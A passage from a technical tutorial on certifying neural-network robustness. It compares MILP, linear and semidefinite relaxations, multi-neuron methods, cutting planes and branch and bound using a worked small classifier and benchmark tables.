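If δ may take any value from 0 to 1, the constraints describe the triangle relaxation instead. Some δ satisfies both upper limits exactly when a/u ≤ (z − l − a)/(−l), which rearranges to the triangle's upper line, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). For the small classifier, the linear program reaches its minimum of −0.5 at the input (1, 0) by treating both neurons as three-quarters active (δ = 0.75).

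With whole numbers only, the small classifier has four cases. The smallest margin against class 1 is 0.5 if one or both neurons are active and 2.5 if neither is. The margin is therefore always at least 0.5, which proves the input safe. A MILP solver usually doesn't check every case, because it can use relaxed problems to rule out many at once.

The solver's running time depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues reported these averages per image for MNIST classifiers at ε = 0.1:

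| Network | ReLU neurons | Unstable | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained for verification | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| Large convolutional, trained for verification | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |

The first two networks have the same architecture, but the second took almost 40 times as long. The third has ten times as many neurons as the second and took a third of the time. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 neurons, also trained for verification, the solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of images. So the count of unstable neurons from the previous step also helps a user decide whether to try an exact solver.

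Tight limits l and u speed up solving here too. In another test, the average solving time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds when Tjeng and colleagues computed the limits for all possible images instead of only those in the input region. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN still uses MILP for smaller networks, with limits from α-CROWN.

A solver that runs out of time does not settle the question, but it may still narrow the range between A and B.

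### How many safe inputs did relaxations miss?

In 2019, Salman and colleagues ran PGD, MILP and linear relaxations on the same networks, so it is possible to count the safe inputs that the relaxations left unknown. The experiments, including the radius searches above, took more than 22 years of processor time. The networks in this table have two hidden layers of 100 neurons and classify MNIST digits. Some were trained normally, some on adversarial examples, and some with a loss computed from relaxed bounds to make verification easier.

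The experiment measured robust error, the share of test images for which the network gives a wrong answer somewhere in the input region. Counterexamples give a lower bound on this share. Safety proofs give an upper bound, since every image without a proof might be unsafe. All figures are percentages of test images:

| Training | ε | Shown unsafe by MILP | No proof from MILP | No proof from full linear program | No proof from greedy method |
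|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.16 | 13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| Normal | 0.05 | 53.37 | 94.04 | 97.95 | 99.39 |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.18 | 5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 6.11 | 11.38 | 23.29 | 33.09 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25 | 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| For verification | 0.1 | 14.45 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, MILP proved 65.63% of the images safe, the full linear program 38.41%, and the greedy method 28.66%. All three methods are sound, so at least 65.63% of the images are safe. The full linear program therefore returned "unknown" on safe images that make up at least 27.22% of the total, and the greedy method did so on at least 36.97%.

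These are minimum figures, because MILP reached its one-hour limit on some images. It showed that 16.25% of the images were unsafe, so at most 83.75% are safe. The safe images that the full linear program failed to verify therefore make up between 27% and 45% of all images, and between 41% and 54% of the safe ones.

The minimum figure can be misleading when the exact solver often fails. For the normally trained network at ε = 0.05, the same subtraction shows that the full linear program missed at least 4 points, but the real number could be much higher because MILP left about 41% of the images undecided.

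For the network trained for verification, MILP settled every image, so the results are exact. The full linear program failed to verify safe images amounting to 2.8% of all images, and the greedy method failed on 3.9%. This network was more robust than the adversarially trained one at the same ε. Its robust error was 14.45%, while MILP showed that the other network's was at least 16.25%. It misclassified slightly more unaltered images, 4.09% compared with 3.33%.

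The networks are tiny by current standards, and the best verifiers now also split the problem into cases. But without splitting, α-CROWN cannot compute tighter bounds than the full linear program, so on these networks it would fail to verify at least as many safe images.

Salman and colleagues also compared radii on larger networks. For MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, PGD found adversarial examples at radii 1.5 to 5 times as large as those the full linear program certified. For networks trained for verification, the ratio was below 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was roughly 1.5 to 2 for every kind of training.

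These factors come from ten images per dataset. For a network with 10,000 neurons, ten images require about 100,000 linear programs, which would take 11 days if run one after another at ten seconds each. The sample shows that big gaps occur but is too small to estimate precisely how common they are. The factors may also overstate the looseness, because the attacked radius can be larger than the distance to the nearest counterexample.

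### Why the gap has two causes

Many papers lack exact results and report only verified accuracy and accuracy under attack, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the attack fails to break. Maleki and Adibi (2026) point out in *Cascading Robustness Verification* that the true share of safe images lies between the two. The gap therefore contains both safe images that the verifier could not prove safe and unsafe images that the attack failed to break.

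The networks trained for verification show how much each group can contribute, since MILP settled every image. The figures are again percentages of test images, and the gap is between accuracy under PGD and accuracy verified by the full linear program:

| ε | Accuracy under PGD | Truly safe | Verified | Gap | Due to failed attacks | Due to loose bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.61 | 85.55 | 82.76 | 3.85 | 1.06 | 2.79 |
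| 0.2 | 66.15 | 63.67 | 62.50 | 3.65 | 2.48 | 1.17 |
| 0.3 | 42.71 | 40.15 | 39.83 | 2.88 | 2.56 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 18.15 | 16.83 | 16.38 | 1.77 | 1.32 | 0.45 |

Loose bounds cause almost three-quarters of the gap at ε = 0.1, but failed attacks cause almost nine-tenths of it at ε = 0.3, where a perfect verifier would prove only another 0.32% of the images safe. The size of the gap alone therefore doesn't show whether improving the verifier or the attack would narrow it more.

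If no exact solver is available, a stronger verifier can take its place. When it proves an input safe that a weaker verifier left unknown, the weaker verifier's bound was loose. In one MNIST example from Maleki and Adibi, accuracy under attack was 48%. A linear programming method verified 14% of the inputs, a semidefinite one verified 22%, and the two together verified 36%, so they had no verified inputs in common. At least 22% of the inputs were therefore safe but unknown to the linear method, and at least 14% were safe but unknown to the semidefinite one. Another 12% withstood the attack, but neither method verified them, so they could be safe or unsafe.

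### Measurements from 2026

Chiu and colleagues published figures in 2026 that allow the same calculation for ℓ2 regions. This table compares α-CROWN with their strongest method, which tracks the shape of the pre-activation set more closely and also splits the problem into cases. The last column is the difference between the two verified accuracies, in percentage points:

| Dataset and training | ℓ2 radius | Accuracy under PGD | Strongest method | α-CROWN | Safe but unknown to α-CROWN, at least |
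|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.25 | 98.5% | 96.5% | 0% | 96.5 |
| MNIST, normal | 0.15 | 98% | 86.5% | 3% | 83.5 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 8/255 | 75.5% | 61.5% | 5% | 56.5 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 32/255 | 63.5% | 49% | 0.5% | 48.5 |

On the first network, α-CROWN returned "unknown" for every safe image, and at least 96.5% of the images were safe. Only 2% of the images remain undecided for that network, compared with 14.5% for the last one. These results are an extreme case because α-CROWN encloses pre-activations in boxes, which fit Euclidean balls badly, so they do not show how often it fails on ℓ∞ regions.

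For ℓ∞ regions, Ladner and colleagues report results for α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN with splitting, on six image classifiers trained for verification. With 1,000 seconds per image, it left 2,994 of 60,000 cases (5%) undecided. The rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks.

Undecided cases can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, α,β-CROWN verified 66.04% of images on one network and left 6.58% undecided. On a wider version, it verified 60.28% and left 14.33% undecided. The true share of safe images is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the second, so the wider network could be more robust despite its lower verified accuracy.

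Tighter bounds sometimes change few verdicts. *Veriphi* reports that, on a digit classifier trained with PGD, CROWN verified 62% of images at ε = 0.08 and α-CROWN verified 65%, and that adding splitting did not increase that share. These figures do not show how many of the remaining 35% are unsafe, so a user would have to attack those images before trying a stronger verifier.

### From symptom to remedy

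| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The attack finds a margin of zero or less | The input is unsafe | Return "falsified" with the counterexample |
| The attack's smallest margin is barely positive | The input is unsafe or only just safe | Add restarts, then try an exact solver |
| The bound is just below zero and the attack's margin is large | The bound is slightly too loose | Optimise the slopes separately for each margin |
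| Neurons have computed ranges that include zero but never change sign in samples | Intermediate bounds are loose | Tighten the limits of those neurons, starting with the earliest layer |
| Tighter intermediate bounds do not help | The verifier relaxes each neuron separately | Bound several neurons together or split the problem |
| Few neurons are unstable, but the bound is still negative | The relaxation is too loose, but the case is small | Solve it exactly with MILP |
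| Most neurons in every layer really are unstable | The region is too large for this network and verifier | Use a smaller ε or retrain the network for verification |

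## Bounding several neurons together

The bound against class 1 is −0.5 because the separate triangles for a1 and a2 let the two outputs add up to 3, although their sum never exceeds 2 in the real network. A joint relaxation also uses the fact that x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 cannot both be 2, which is enough to prove the small classifier safe.

### One inequality for two neurons

The two pre-activations, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, fill the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2,

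a1 + a2 = (z1 + z2)/2 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 1

This is one of the inequalities that describe the convex hull of the two ReLUs over the diamond. The separate upper lines add up to x1 + 2, so the joint inequality is tighter by 1. It gives a lower bound of 1.5 − x1 on the margin, and this bound's minimum is 0.5, which equals the margin's true minimum. Optimised slopes already gave a lower bound of 0.5 on the margin against class 2, so both lower bounds are now positive and the verifier returns "verified".

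Grouping the two neurons tightens the relaxation only because the input region is a diamond, where the range of z2 depends on z1. In a box, z1 and z2 vary independently, so any point on one ReLU's graph can occur with any point on the other's. The convex hull of these combinations is the Cartesian product of the two triangle relaxations, so grouping the neurons adds no new inequality.

Imposing the diamond after computing the hull does not help either. The linear program reached −0.5 at z1 = z2 = 1, with both outputs at 1.5. That point is a weighted average of the ReLUs' inputs and outputs at the four corners of the box, with weight 9/16 on (2, 2), 3/16 each on (2, −2) and (−2, 2), and 1/16 on (−2, −2). The average (1, 1) lies in the diamond even though none of the corners does. A verifier therefore has to restrict the pre-activations to the diamond before computing the hull.

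### Groups of neurons: k-ReLU and PRIMA

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues introduced this idea as k-ReLU in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (2019). Their method computes a joint hull for a group of k unstable neurons in the same layer. It starts from extra bounds on combinations of pre-activations and turns them into bounds on combinations of outputs (*A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, 2021).

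The extra bounds limit sums and differences of the pre-activations, and backward substitution can compute them. With coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, a group of k neurons has 3ᵏ − 1 such bounds, or 8 for two neurons and 26 for three. In the small classifier, z1 + z2 equals 2x1 and z1 − z2 equals 2x2, so the sum and the difference both lie between −2 and 2. These bounds describe the diamond exactly.

*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) computes the hull in steps. It cuts the region of pre-activations into parts where no ReLU input changes sign, adds the outputs one at a time, and merges the parts back together. Its worked example uses almost the same diamond and arrives at the same inequality, which we can check part by part. Where both pre-activations are positive, a1 + a2 equals z1 + z2, and the inequality reduces to z1 + z2 ≤ 2, which is one edge of the diamond. The other three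 parts each give one of the other edges. Because the inequality is linear and holds in every part, it also holds on their convex hull.

Neither method can bound a whole layer jointly, because the computation needed for an exact convex hull grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Even a layer of 100 neurons has 161,700 groups of three, so PRIMA uses a selection of overlapping groups. Computing the exact hull for four ReLUs takes several minutes, while PRIMA approximates it in less than 50 milliseconds with little loss of precision. The resulting inequalities go into a linear program, and solving it on CPUs accounts for most of the running time.

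Müller and colleagues tested the first 1,000 MNIST test images on normally trained networks. The table gives the percentage of images verified and the seconds per image. The last column is an upper limit on what any sound verifier could prove.

| Hidden layers | ε | k-ReLU | PRIMA | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 neurons | 0.026 | 44.1 (307 s) | 51.0 (159 s) | 84.2 |
| 8 of 100 neurons | 0.026 | 36.9 (171 s) | 42.8 (301 s) | 82.0 |
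| 5 of 200 neurons | 0.015 | 57.4 (187 s) | 69.0 (224 s) | 90.1 |
| 8 of 200 neurons | 0.015 | 50.6 (464 s) | 62.4 (395 s) | 91.1 |

DeepPoly verified only about 16% of the images on the first network. Joint inequalities don't account for all of PRIMA's improvement over DeepPoly, because the PRIMA runs also tightened the intermediate bounds with linear programs and, in the second layer, with MILP. On the same network, up to a third of the images may be safe even though PRIMA returns "unknown" for them.

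The extra time does not always improve the result much. On a steering network with 107,032 neurons, a version of DeepPoly for graphics cards gave a certified average error of 10.35 degrees at ε = 1/255 and took 1.55 seconds on average. PRIMA lowered the certified average error to 10.17 degrees but took 130 seconds on average.

### One neuron together with its inputs

A verifier can also use the dependence between a1 and a2 without grouping them. Huchette, Patel and Ma (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, describe the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU as a function of all the inputs to its affine layer, when those inputs lie in a box. For a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) on the square, the upper limits are

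a1 ≤ 1 + x1

a1 ≤ 1 + x2

The triangle's upper line, (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, is the average of the two limits on a1, 1 + x1 and 1 + x2, so it is looser than the smaller one when the two differ. For a2, the limits are 1 + x1 and 1 − x2. Adding a1 ≤ 1 + x2 and a2 ≤ 1 − x2 gives a1 + a2 ≤ 2, so the margin is again at least 0.5.

The limit of −0.5 for single-neuron methods does not apply here, because it covers only verifiers that relax each ReLU over the range of its pre-activation alone. In deeper layers, a neuron's inputs are the outputs of earlier neurons. The values these outputs can take together rarely fill a box, so enclosing them in one loses information.

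This relaxation verified 42.9% of the images on the first network in the table, at 137 seconds each, and 52.8% on the last, at 3,451 seconds each. Its code had not been released when Müller and colleagues made the comparison, so the times may not be comparable with the others.

### Cutting planes

When a MILP solver lets its on-off variables δ take fractions, it can tighten the relaxation by adding a cutting plane, a linear inequality that every whole-number solution satisfies but some fractional solutions violate. The joint inequality for the small classifier, a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1, is an example. The fractional solution that gives −0.5 violates it, because the left side is 3 and the right side is 2.

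Ordinary bound propagation has no place for such inequalities, especially if they involve δ or neurons in distant layers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, added one with a method called GCP-CROWN. It multiplies each cut by a number β ≥ 0 and adds it to the margin before substituting backwards. For the small classifier, the starting expression becomes

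2.5 − a1 − a2 + β(a1 + a2 − x1 − 1)

The bracket is never positive for values the network can take, so the expression never exceeds the margin. For β between 0 and 1, substituting the usual upper lines into the expression gives 0.5 + β − x1, whose minimum is −0.5 + β. Gradient ascent can therefore raise the bound from −0.5 to 0.5 by increasing β from 0 to 1, just as it tunes the slopes.

The cuts come from a standard MILP solver with case-splitting switched off, which runs on CPUs while a GPU computes the bounds. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that leading verifiers timed out on some cases that a MILP solver finished quickly, sometimes without splitting. Combined with splitting, GCP-CROWN solved every case in the oval20 benchmark, in under five seconds on average. On the harder oval21, it verified twice as many cases as the best tool in the 2021 competition.

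*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduces BICCOS, which derives cuts from cases the verifier has proved. In the small classifier, suppose the verifier has proved the case in which both neurons are active, where the margin is 2.5 − 2x1. It can then require δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1 in the remaining cases. The MILP constraints include a1 ≤ 2δ1 and a2 ≤ 2δ2, so a1 + a2 is at most 2, and the margin is at least 0.5 in all those cases at once. The only real inputs the cut excludes are ones the verifier has already proved safe.

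BICCOS solved benchmarks that were too large for earlier cutting-plane methods. But on 14 networks that Chiu and colleagues tested with ℓ2 regions, it verified only 0 to 1.5 percentage points more images than β-CROWN, which extends α-CROWN with splitting. GCP-CROWN was not in the comparison because its solver cannot generate suitable cuts for these regions.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations connect neurons through products of their values. One version writes a ReLU's output as (z + r)/2, where r stands for |z|. The constraints r ≥ |z| and r² ≤ z² force r to equal |z|, but the second is not linear. The relaxation replaces every product of two variables with a new variable, arranges the new variables in a matrix, and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. Every matrix of true products has this property, so the relaxation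 is sound. Because the matrix contains products of different neurons' values, it can capture dependencies that separate triangles miss.

These relaxations can prove some inputs safe that linear ones cannot, as in the MNIST example from the previous section. But general semidefinite solvers are slow. Müller and colleagues say that one method designed for large networks takes many hours per image, and Chiu and colleagues consider full semidefinite relaxations impractical above about 10,000 neurons. Computing every intermediate bound this way would take even longer, so these methods usually get their intermediate bounds from a faster but looser method.

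### Why boxes fit balls badly

Semidefinite methods are most useful for ℓ2 regions, which are Euclidean balls. In a ball of radius r around the origin, a coordinate can reach r only if all the others are 0. The smallest box containing the ball lets all n coordinates reach r at once, so it has a corner at (r, r, …, r), which by Pythagoras is r√n from the centre.

The small classifier shows how this loosens a bound. Let the input region be a disc of radius ρ instead of a square, and consider the margin against class 1, which depends only on a1 and a2. Their pre-activations satisfy

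z1² + z2² = 2(x1² + x2²) ≤ 2ρ²

so they fill a disc of radius √2ρ. α-CROWN uses only the separate ranges, from −√2ρ to √2ρ, and its upper lines add up to x1 + √2ρ. On the disc, however, |z1| + |z2| is at most 2ρ, which gives a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + ρ. The constant term is smaller by a factor of √2, the square root of the number of neurons. At ρ = 1.1, α-CROWN's bound on the margin is about −0.16. The disc gives 0.3, the true minimum.

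*SDP-CROWN* derives linear bounds of this kind from a semidefinite relaxation. The formula adds one parameter per layer, which gradient ascent tunes along with the slopes, so the verifier does not need a semidefinite solver. For a one-neuron network and a ball centred at zero, the bound can be up to √n times tighter than ordinary bound propagation. The method runs on networks with 65,000 neurons and more than two million parameters.

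Chiu and colleagues compared α-CROWN and SDP-CROWN on a large convolutional MNIST network at radius 0.3. α-CROWN verified none of the images, while SDP-CROWN verified 79.5%, close to the upper limit of 84% established by PGD attacks. SDP-CROWN took 33 seconds per image, compared with 8 for α-CROWN.

Boxes fit even worse when an attacker may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. The smallest box around the set of images the attacker can produce contains every possible image. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) calculates this set's convex hull and the exact minimum of a linear function over it. If the attacker may change t pixels, this minimum subtracts only the t most harmful changes, whereas the minimum over the box subtracts the most harmful change to every pixel. Using the tighter minimum made an exact verifier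 for such attacks 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

### Keeping the shape of a tilted ellipsoid

The MNIST network above was trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its output can change. SDP-CROWN is much weaker on networks without this property. A weight matrix usually turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, but SDP-CROWN can only use axis-aligned ellipsoids, so it encloses the tilted ellipsoid in a larger, axis-aligned one.

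The loss can be large when two neurons are nearly identical. Suppose their pre-activations are x1 + 0.1x2 and x1 − 0.1x2, with the inputs in a disc of radius 1. Their difference is 0.2x2, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The possible pairs of values therefore fill a thin ellipse along the diagonal. SDP-CROWN's formula encloses this ellipse in a disc of radius √2, which allows differences from −2 to 2, a range ten times too wide. Intersecting the disc with the box does not narrow this range.

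Chiu and colleagues addressed this with a newer method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, which keeps the image of the previous layer's ellipsoid under the weight matrix, including its tilt. When the inputs form a ball, this image describes the first layer's pre-activations exactly. The method also optimises the slopes freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN's family.

Handling the tilted shape exactly would again require a large semidefinite constraint at every step. The method instead requires each diagonal entry of the matrix to be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This condition is easy to check and guarantees that a symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite, so the bound stays sound. The bound may be looser, however, because the condition is stricter than necessary. The method also optimises a set of scaling factors, which recovers some of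 the lost tightness. Convolutional layers need the least computation, because two inputs interact only if some convolution window contains both.

The next table gives verified accuracy, in per cent, for the five networks without Lipschitz regularisation. SDP-CROWN and the new method use no splitting, while BICCOS splits with a limit of 150 seconds per image. The gain is the new method's improvement over the better of SDP-CROWN and BICCOS, which both beat the other baselines on all five networks.

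| Network | ℓ2 radius | SDP-CROWN | BICCOS | Affine-image SDP-CROWN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 0.15 | 42 | 30.5 | 69 | 27 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.25 | 33 | 3.5 | 90.5 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 8/255 | 34.5 | 25 | 51.5 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (CNN-A-Adv) | 32/255 | 9 | 13.5 | 39.5 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (CNN-A-Adv4) | 32/255 | 14.5 | 13.5 | 37.5 | 23 |

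Adding splitting to the new method raises the gains to between 27 and 63.5 points. Without splitting, the method took 21 to 25 seconds per image on the three CIFAR-10 networks, about three times as long as SDP-CROWN. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, it was faster than SDP-CROWN, taking 4.4 seconds compared with 7.8.

On nine networks with small Lipschitz constants, the gain over SDP-CROWN was only 2 to 11.5 points, since the upright ellipsoids were already a good fit. The method supports only ReLU networks so far. Its theory also covers ℓ∞ boxes, but the experiments used only ℓ2 regions, so they do not show how much the method would help on the boxes most benchmarks use.

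### Why joint relaxations are still incomplete

Larger groups give tighter bounds, but Mao and colleagues proved that even a joint relaxation of every neuron in a layer is not exact. They considered the best possible layer-by-layer relaxation, which takes the convex set of values from one layer and computes the exact convex hull of the next layer's behaviour on it. On a large network, this would require too much computation for any real verifier.

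Their counterexample has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two neurons in its first hidden layer:

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5x2 − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5)

The output is |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which the network computes with four more ReLUs. If both first-layer neurons are active, u1 + u2 equals −2x1 − 1, which is at most 1. Neither value exceeds 1, so the output is 2 − u1 − u2, which is at least 1. If either neuron is inactive, its value is 0 and its term is 1, so the output is again at least 1. The true minimum is therefore 1.

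The input (−1, −1) gives the hidden values (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output would be 0. No input produces this midpoint, but the constraints for later layers must allow every point in the first layer's relaxation, so they cannot exclude it. The lower bound is therefore at most 0, and a verifier using this relaxation returns "unknown" although the output is never below 1.

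Multiplying the last layer's weights by T raises the error from 1 to at least T, so the error has no upper limit. Mao and colleagues also constructed networks whose computed output range is wider than the true range by any chosen factor, so the problem is not only one of scale. They checked all the proofs in Lean.

Joining several layers does not remove the problem either. Suppose a relaxation can handle 90% of a network's layers at once. Someone can add layers that output their inputs unchanged, placing them between the first hidden layer and the rest until no group the relaxation can handle reaches from one side to the other. The network still computes the same function, but the relaxation again allows the point (1, 1). The same argument works for any share below 100%. A relaxation of all the layers together would be exact, but computing it is as hard as verification. GCP-CROWN's cuts can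 connect any layers, so the theorem puts no fixed limit on them.

### Rewriting the network

Mao and colleagues also showed that rewriting the network can make joint bounds exact. If the true minimum and maximum of an output y are m and n, adding the layers

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n)

leaves the output unchanged on the input region. For any y, the difference between the two ReLUs lies between 0 and n − m. The joint relaxation keeps this relationship, so it returns exactly m and n, however loose its bounds on y were. This is not a practical method, because it requires the very minimum that the verifier is trying to find.

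For one fixed input region, even intervals can achieve the same with a nested formula:

n − ReLU(n − m − ReLU(y − m))

The advantage of joint relaxations is clearer when one network has to have exact bounds on many boxes. The triangle relaxation cannot achieve this for max(x, y), and on the unit square it gives y + ReLU(x − y) an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1. A joint relaxation of the ReLU and the neuron that carries y includes the inequality

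ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y

which makes the upper bound exactly 1. The grouping matters here. k-ReLU joins only unstable neurons, and this network has just one, so it still gives 1.5. The same construction gives exact bounds for the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1, by comparing them one after another.

### Dividing the input region

A verifier can also make the joint relaxation exact by dividing the input region into convex pieces. Mao and colleagues proved that this works if, for every piece, the values entering each later layer also form a convex set. The smallest bound across the pieces is then the true minimum.

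Three pieces are enough for the counterexample: one where the second neuron is inactive, one where only the second is active, and one where both are active. The hidden values (u1, u2) fill two line segments and a triangle, none of which contains (1, 1). The bound on each piece is exactly 1.

Splitting can also make single-neuron relaxations exact, but they may need many more pieces than joint relaxations. Mao and colleagues compared the two on the maximum of d inputs between 0 and 1. DeepPoly needs 2ᵈ⁻¹ pieces to guarantee exact bounds, or 524,288 for 20 inputs, while the best joint relaxation needs only one. The joint relaxation is also exponentially faster in this example because its number of constraints grows only in proportion to d. On general networks, each joint bound may take far more computation than a DeepPoly bound, and Mao and colleagues leave a practical algorithm to future work.

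## Splitting the problem until every part is decided

A verifier can also prove the small classifier safe without any joint inequality, by using branch and bound. This method splits the problem into cases, computes a lower bound on the margin in each, and splits again wherever the bound is not positive. If every case ends up with a positive bound, the input is safe.

### The algorithm

The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the original problem. It repeats three steps:

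1. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on its margin. If the bound is positive, the case is proved and the verifier moves on to the next one.
2. If not, run the real network at the input where the linear bound is lowest. If the margin there is zero or less, stop and return "falsified".
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and add two new cases to the list, one in which its pre-activation is at least 0 and one in which it is at most 0.

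The verdict is "verified" when the list is empty and "unknown" if time runs out first.

In each new case the chosen ReLU is a straight line, so it needs no triangle. Once a case fixes every unstable ReLU, the whole network is linear there, and a linear program finds the exact minimum margin. If the minimum is positive, the case is proved; otherwise, the input that attains it is a counterexample. Cases with contradictory signs contain no inputs, so they count as proved. A network has finitely many ReLUs, so with exact arithmetic and enough time the procedure always ends in "verified" or "falsified", which makes it complete.

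Each split turns one case into two, so n unstable neurons can produce 2ⁿ final cases, which is more than a billion for n = 30. But the verifier decides most cases long before it has fixed every neuron. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the tree of cases that α,β-CROWN produced on five image classifiers. They report trees of 163 to 2,535 nodes, the largest for a digit classifier with 1,024 ReLUs.

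The number of cases also depends on how the network is written. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable but the function stays the same. This makes the property harder to verify.

### Splitting the small classifier on its neurons

For the margin against class 1, the verifier starts from the familiar bound of −0.5 and splits on the sign of x1 + x2. One of the two cases is still open, so it splits that case on the sign of x1 − x2. The table gives the linear bound in each case and its minimum over the square:

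| Case | Linear bound | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 1.5 − (x1 − x2)/2 | 0.5 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2 | −0.5 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x1 | 0.5 |

Three final cases cover the square and all have positive bounds, which proves the margin is positive. The margin against class 2 was proved without splitting, so the verdict is "verified".

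The overall bound is the smallest bound among the cases, and it was still −0.5 after the first split. The remaining error comes from the line over a2, so only a split on a2 removes it.

### How β-CROWN uses the split constraints

The minima in the table are taken over the whole square, although each case covers only part of it. That was good enough here, but it often isn't, and a split can then even loosen the bound.

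Take the margin against class 2, 0.5 + a1 + a2 − x1, in the case x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Here a1 is 0, and the lower line for a2 gives

0.5 + α2(x1 − x2) − x1

The minimum of this over the square is −0.5 for every slope α2 from 0 to 1, which is worse than the unsplit problem's bound of 0.5. With a slope of 1/2, the minimum is at (1, 1), where x1 + x2 is 2, so the input that gives the bad bound is outside the case.

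Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) solved this problem in *Beta-CROWN*. Their method, β-CROWN, adds the split constraint to the margin with a multiplier β ≥ 0, as GCP-CROWN later did with cutting planes. For the constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the linear bound becomes

0.5 + (α2 + β − 1)x1 + (β − α2)x2

With α2 and β both equal to 1/2, the two coefficients vanish and the bound is 0.5, the exact minimum.

The same rule applies to neurons in every layer. When backward substitution reaches a split neuron with pre-activation z, it replaces the ReLU with z and subtracts βz in the active case, or replaces it with 0 and adds βz in the inactive case. It then continues towards the input. Each split neuron has its own multiplier β, and gradient ascent tunes these multipliers together with the slopes. The bound is sound for any non-negative multipliers.

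When the intermediate bounds are fixed, the best slopes and multipliers give the minimum of the triangle linear program with the split constraints. This follows from the same duality argument as for α-CROWN. A graphics card can compute these bounds for many cases at once.

In principle, β-CROWN can also recompute the intermediate bounds in every case. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing programs compute these bounds only once, at the start, because recomputing them takes too long. After each split, the programs optimise only the final bound, so neurons in later layers keep triangles that may be larger than the case requires.

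### Splitting the input region

A verifier can instead cut the input box into smaller boxes. This narrows the range of every pre-activation, so the triangles shrink and some neurons become stable, although the cut does not fix any neuron directly.

For the margin against class 1, suppose the verifier always halves the longest side of an open box. It first cuts the square at x1 = 0. In the left half, both pre-activations lie between −2 and 1, and the bound is 7/6. In the right half they lie between −1 and 2, the upper lines give

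7/6 − (4/3)x1

and the minimum is −1/6. The right half is taller than it is wide, so the next cut is at x2 = 0. In the upper quarter x1 + x2 is never negative, which makes a1 stable, but the bound is

2 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2

which is exactly 0 at (1, 1). The lower quarter is its mirror image and also has a bound of 0, so the verifier cuts both quarters at x1 = 0.5. The pieces have bounds of 5/6 and 1/6, which completes the proof with five final boxes. It took nine bound computations, compared with five for the neuron splits.

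With a different splitting rule, three final boxes would have been enough, because cutting the right half at x1 = 0.5 instead of x2 = 0 gives bounds of 0.7 and 0.1.

Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified have five inputs, and Zhou and colleagues split inputs for these networks and for controllers and database networks. For a 28 by 28 image, halving every pixel's range once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, about 10²³⁶. Image classifiers therefore usually need neuron splits, which can be limited to the few hundred neurons that matter most. Some verifiers use both. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of larger ReLU networks, and the Munich tool CORA splits inputs and neurons at the same time.

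### Choosing the next neuron

In the small classifier, both neurons are equally good first choices. In a large network, a poor choice near the top of the tree adds a lot of computation because the verifier repeats the wasted work in every case below it.

BaBSR, a widely used rule, scores every unstable neuron by estimating how much splitting it would improve the bound, without computing the new bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses these scores to pick a shortlist, tries a split on each candidate, and keeps the one that gives the best bounds. FSB is the standard rule in α,β-CROWN.

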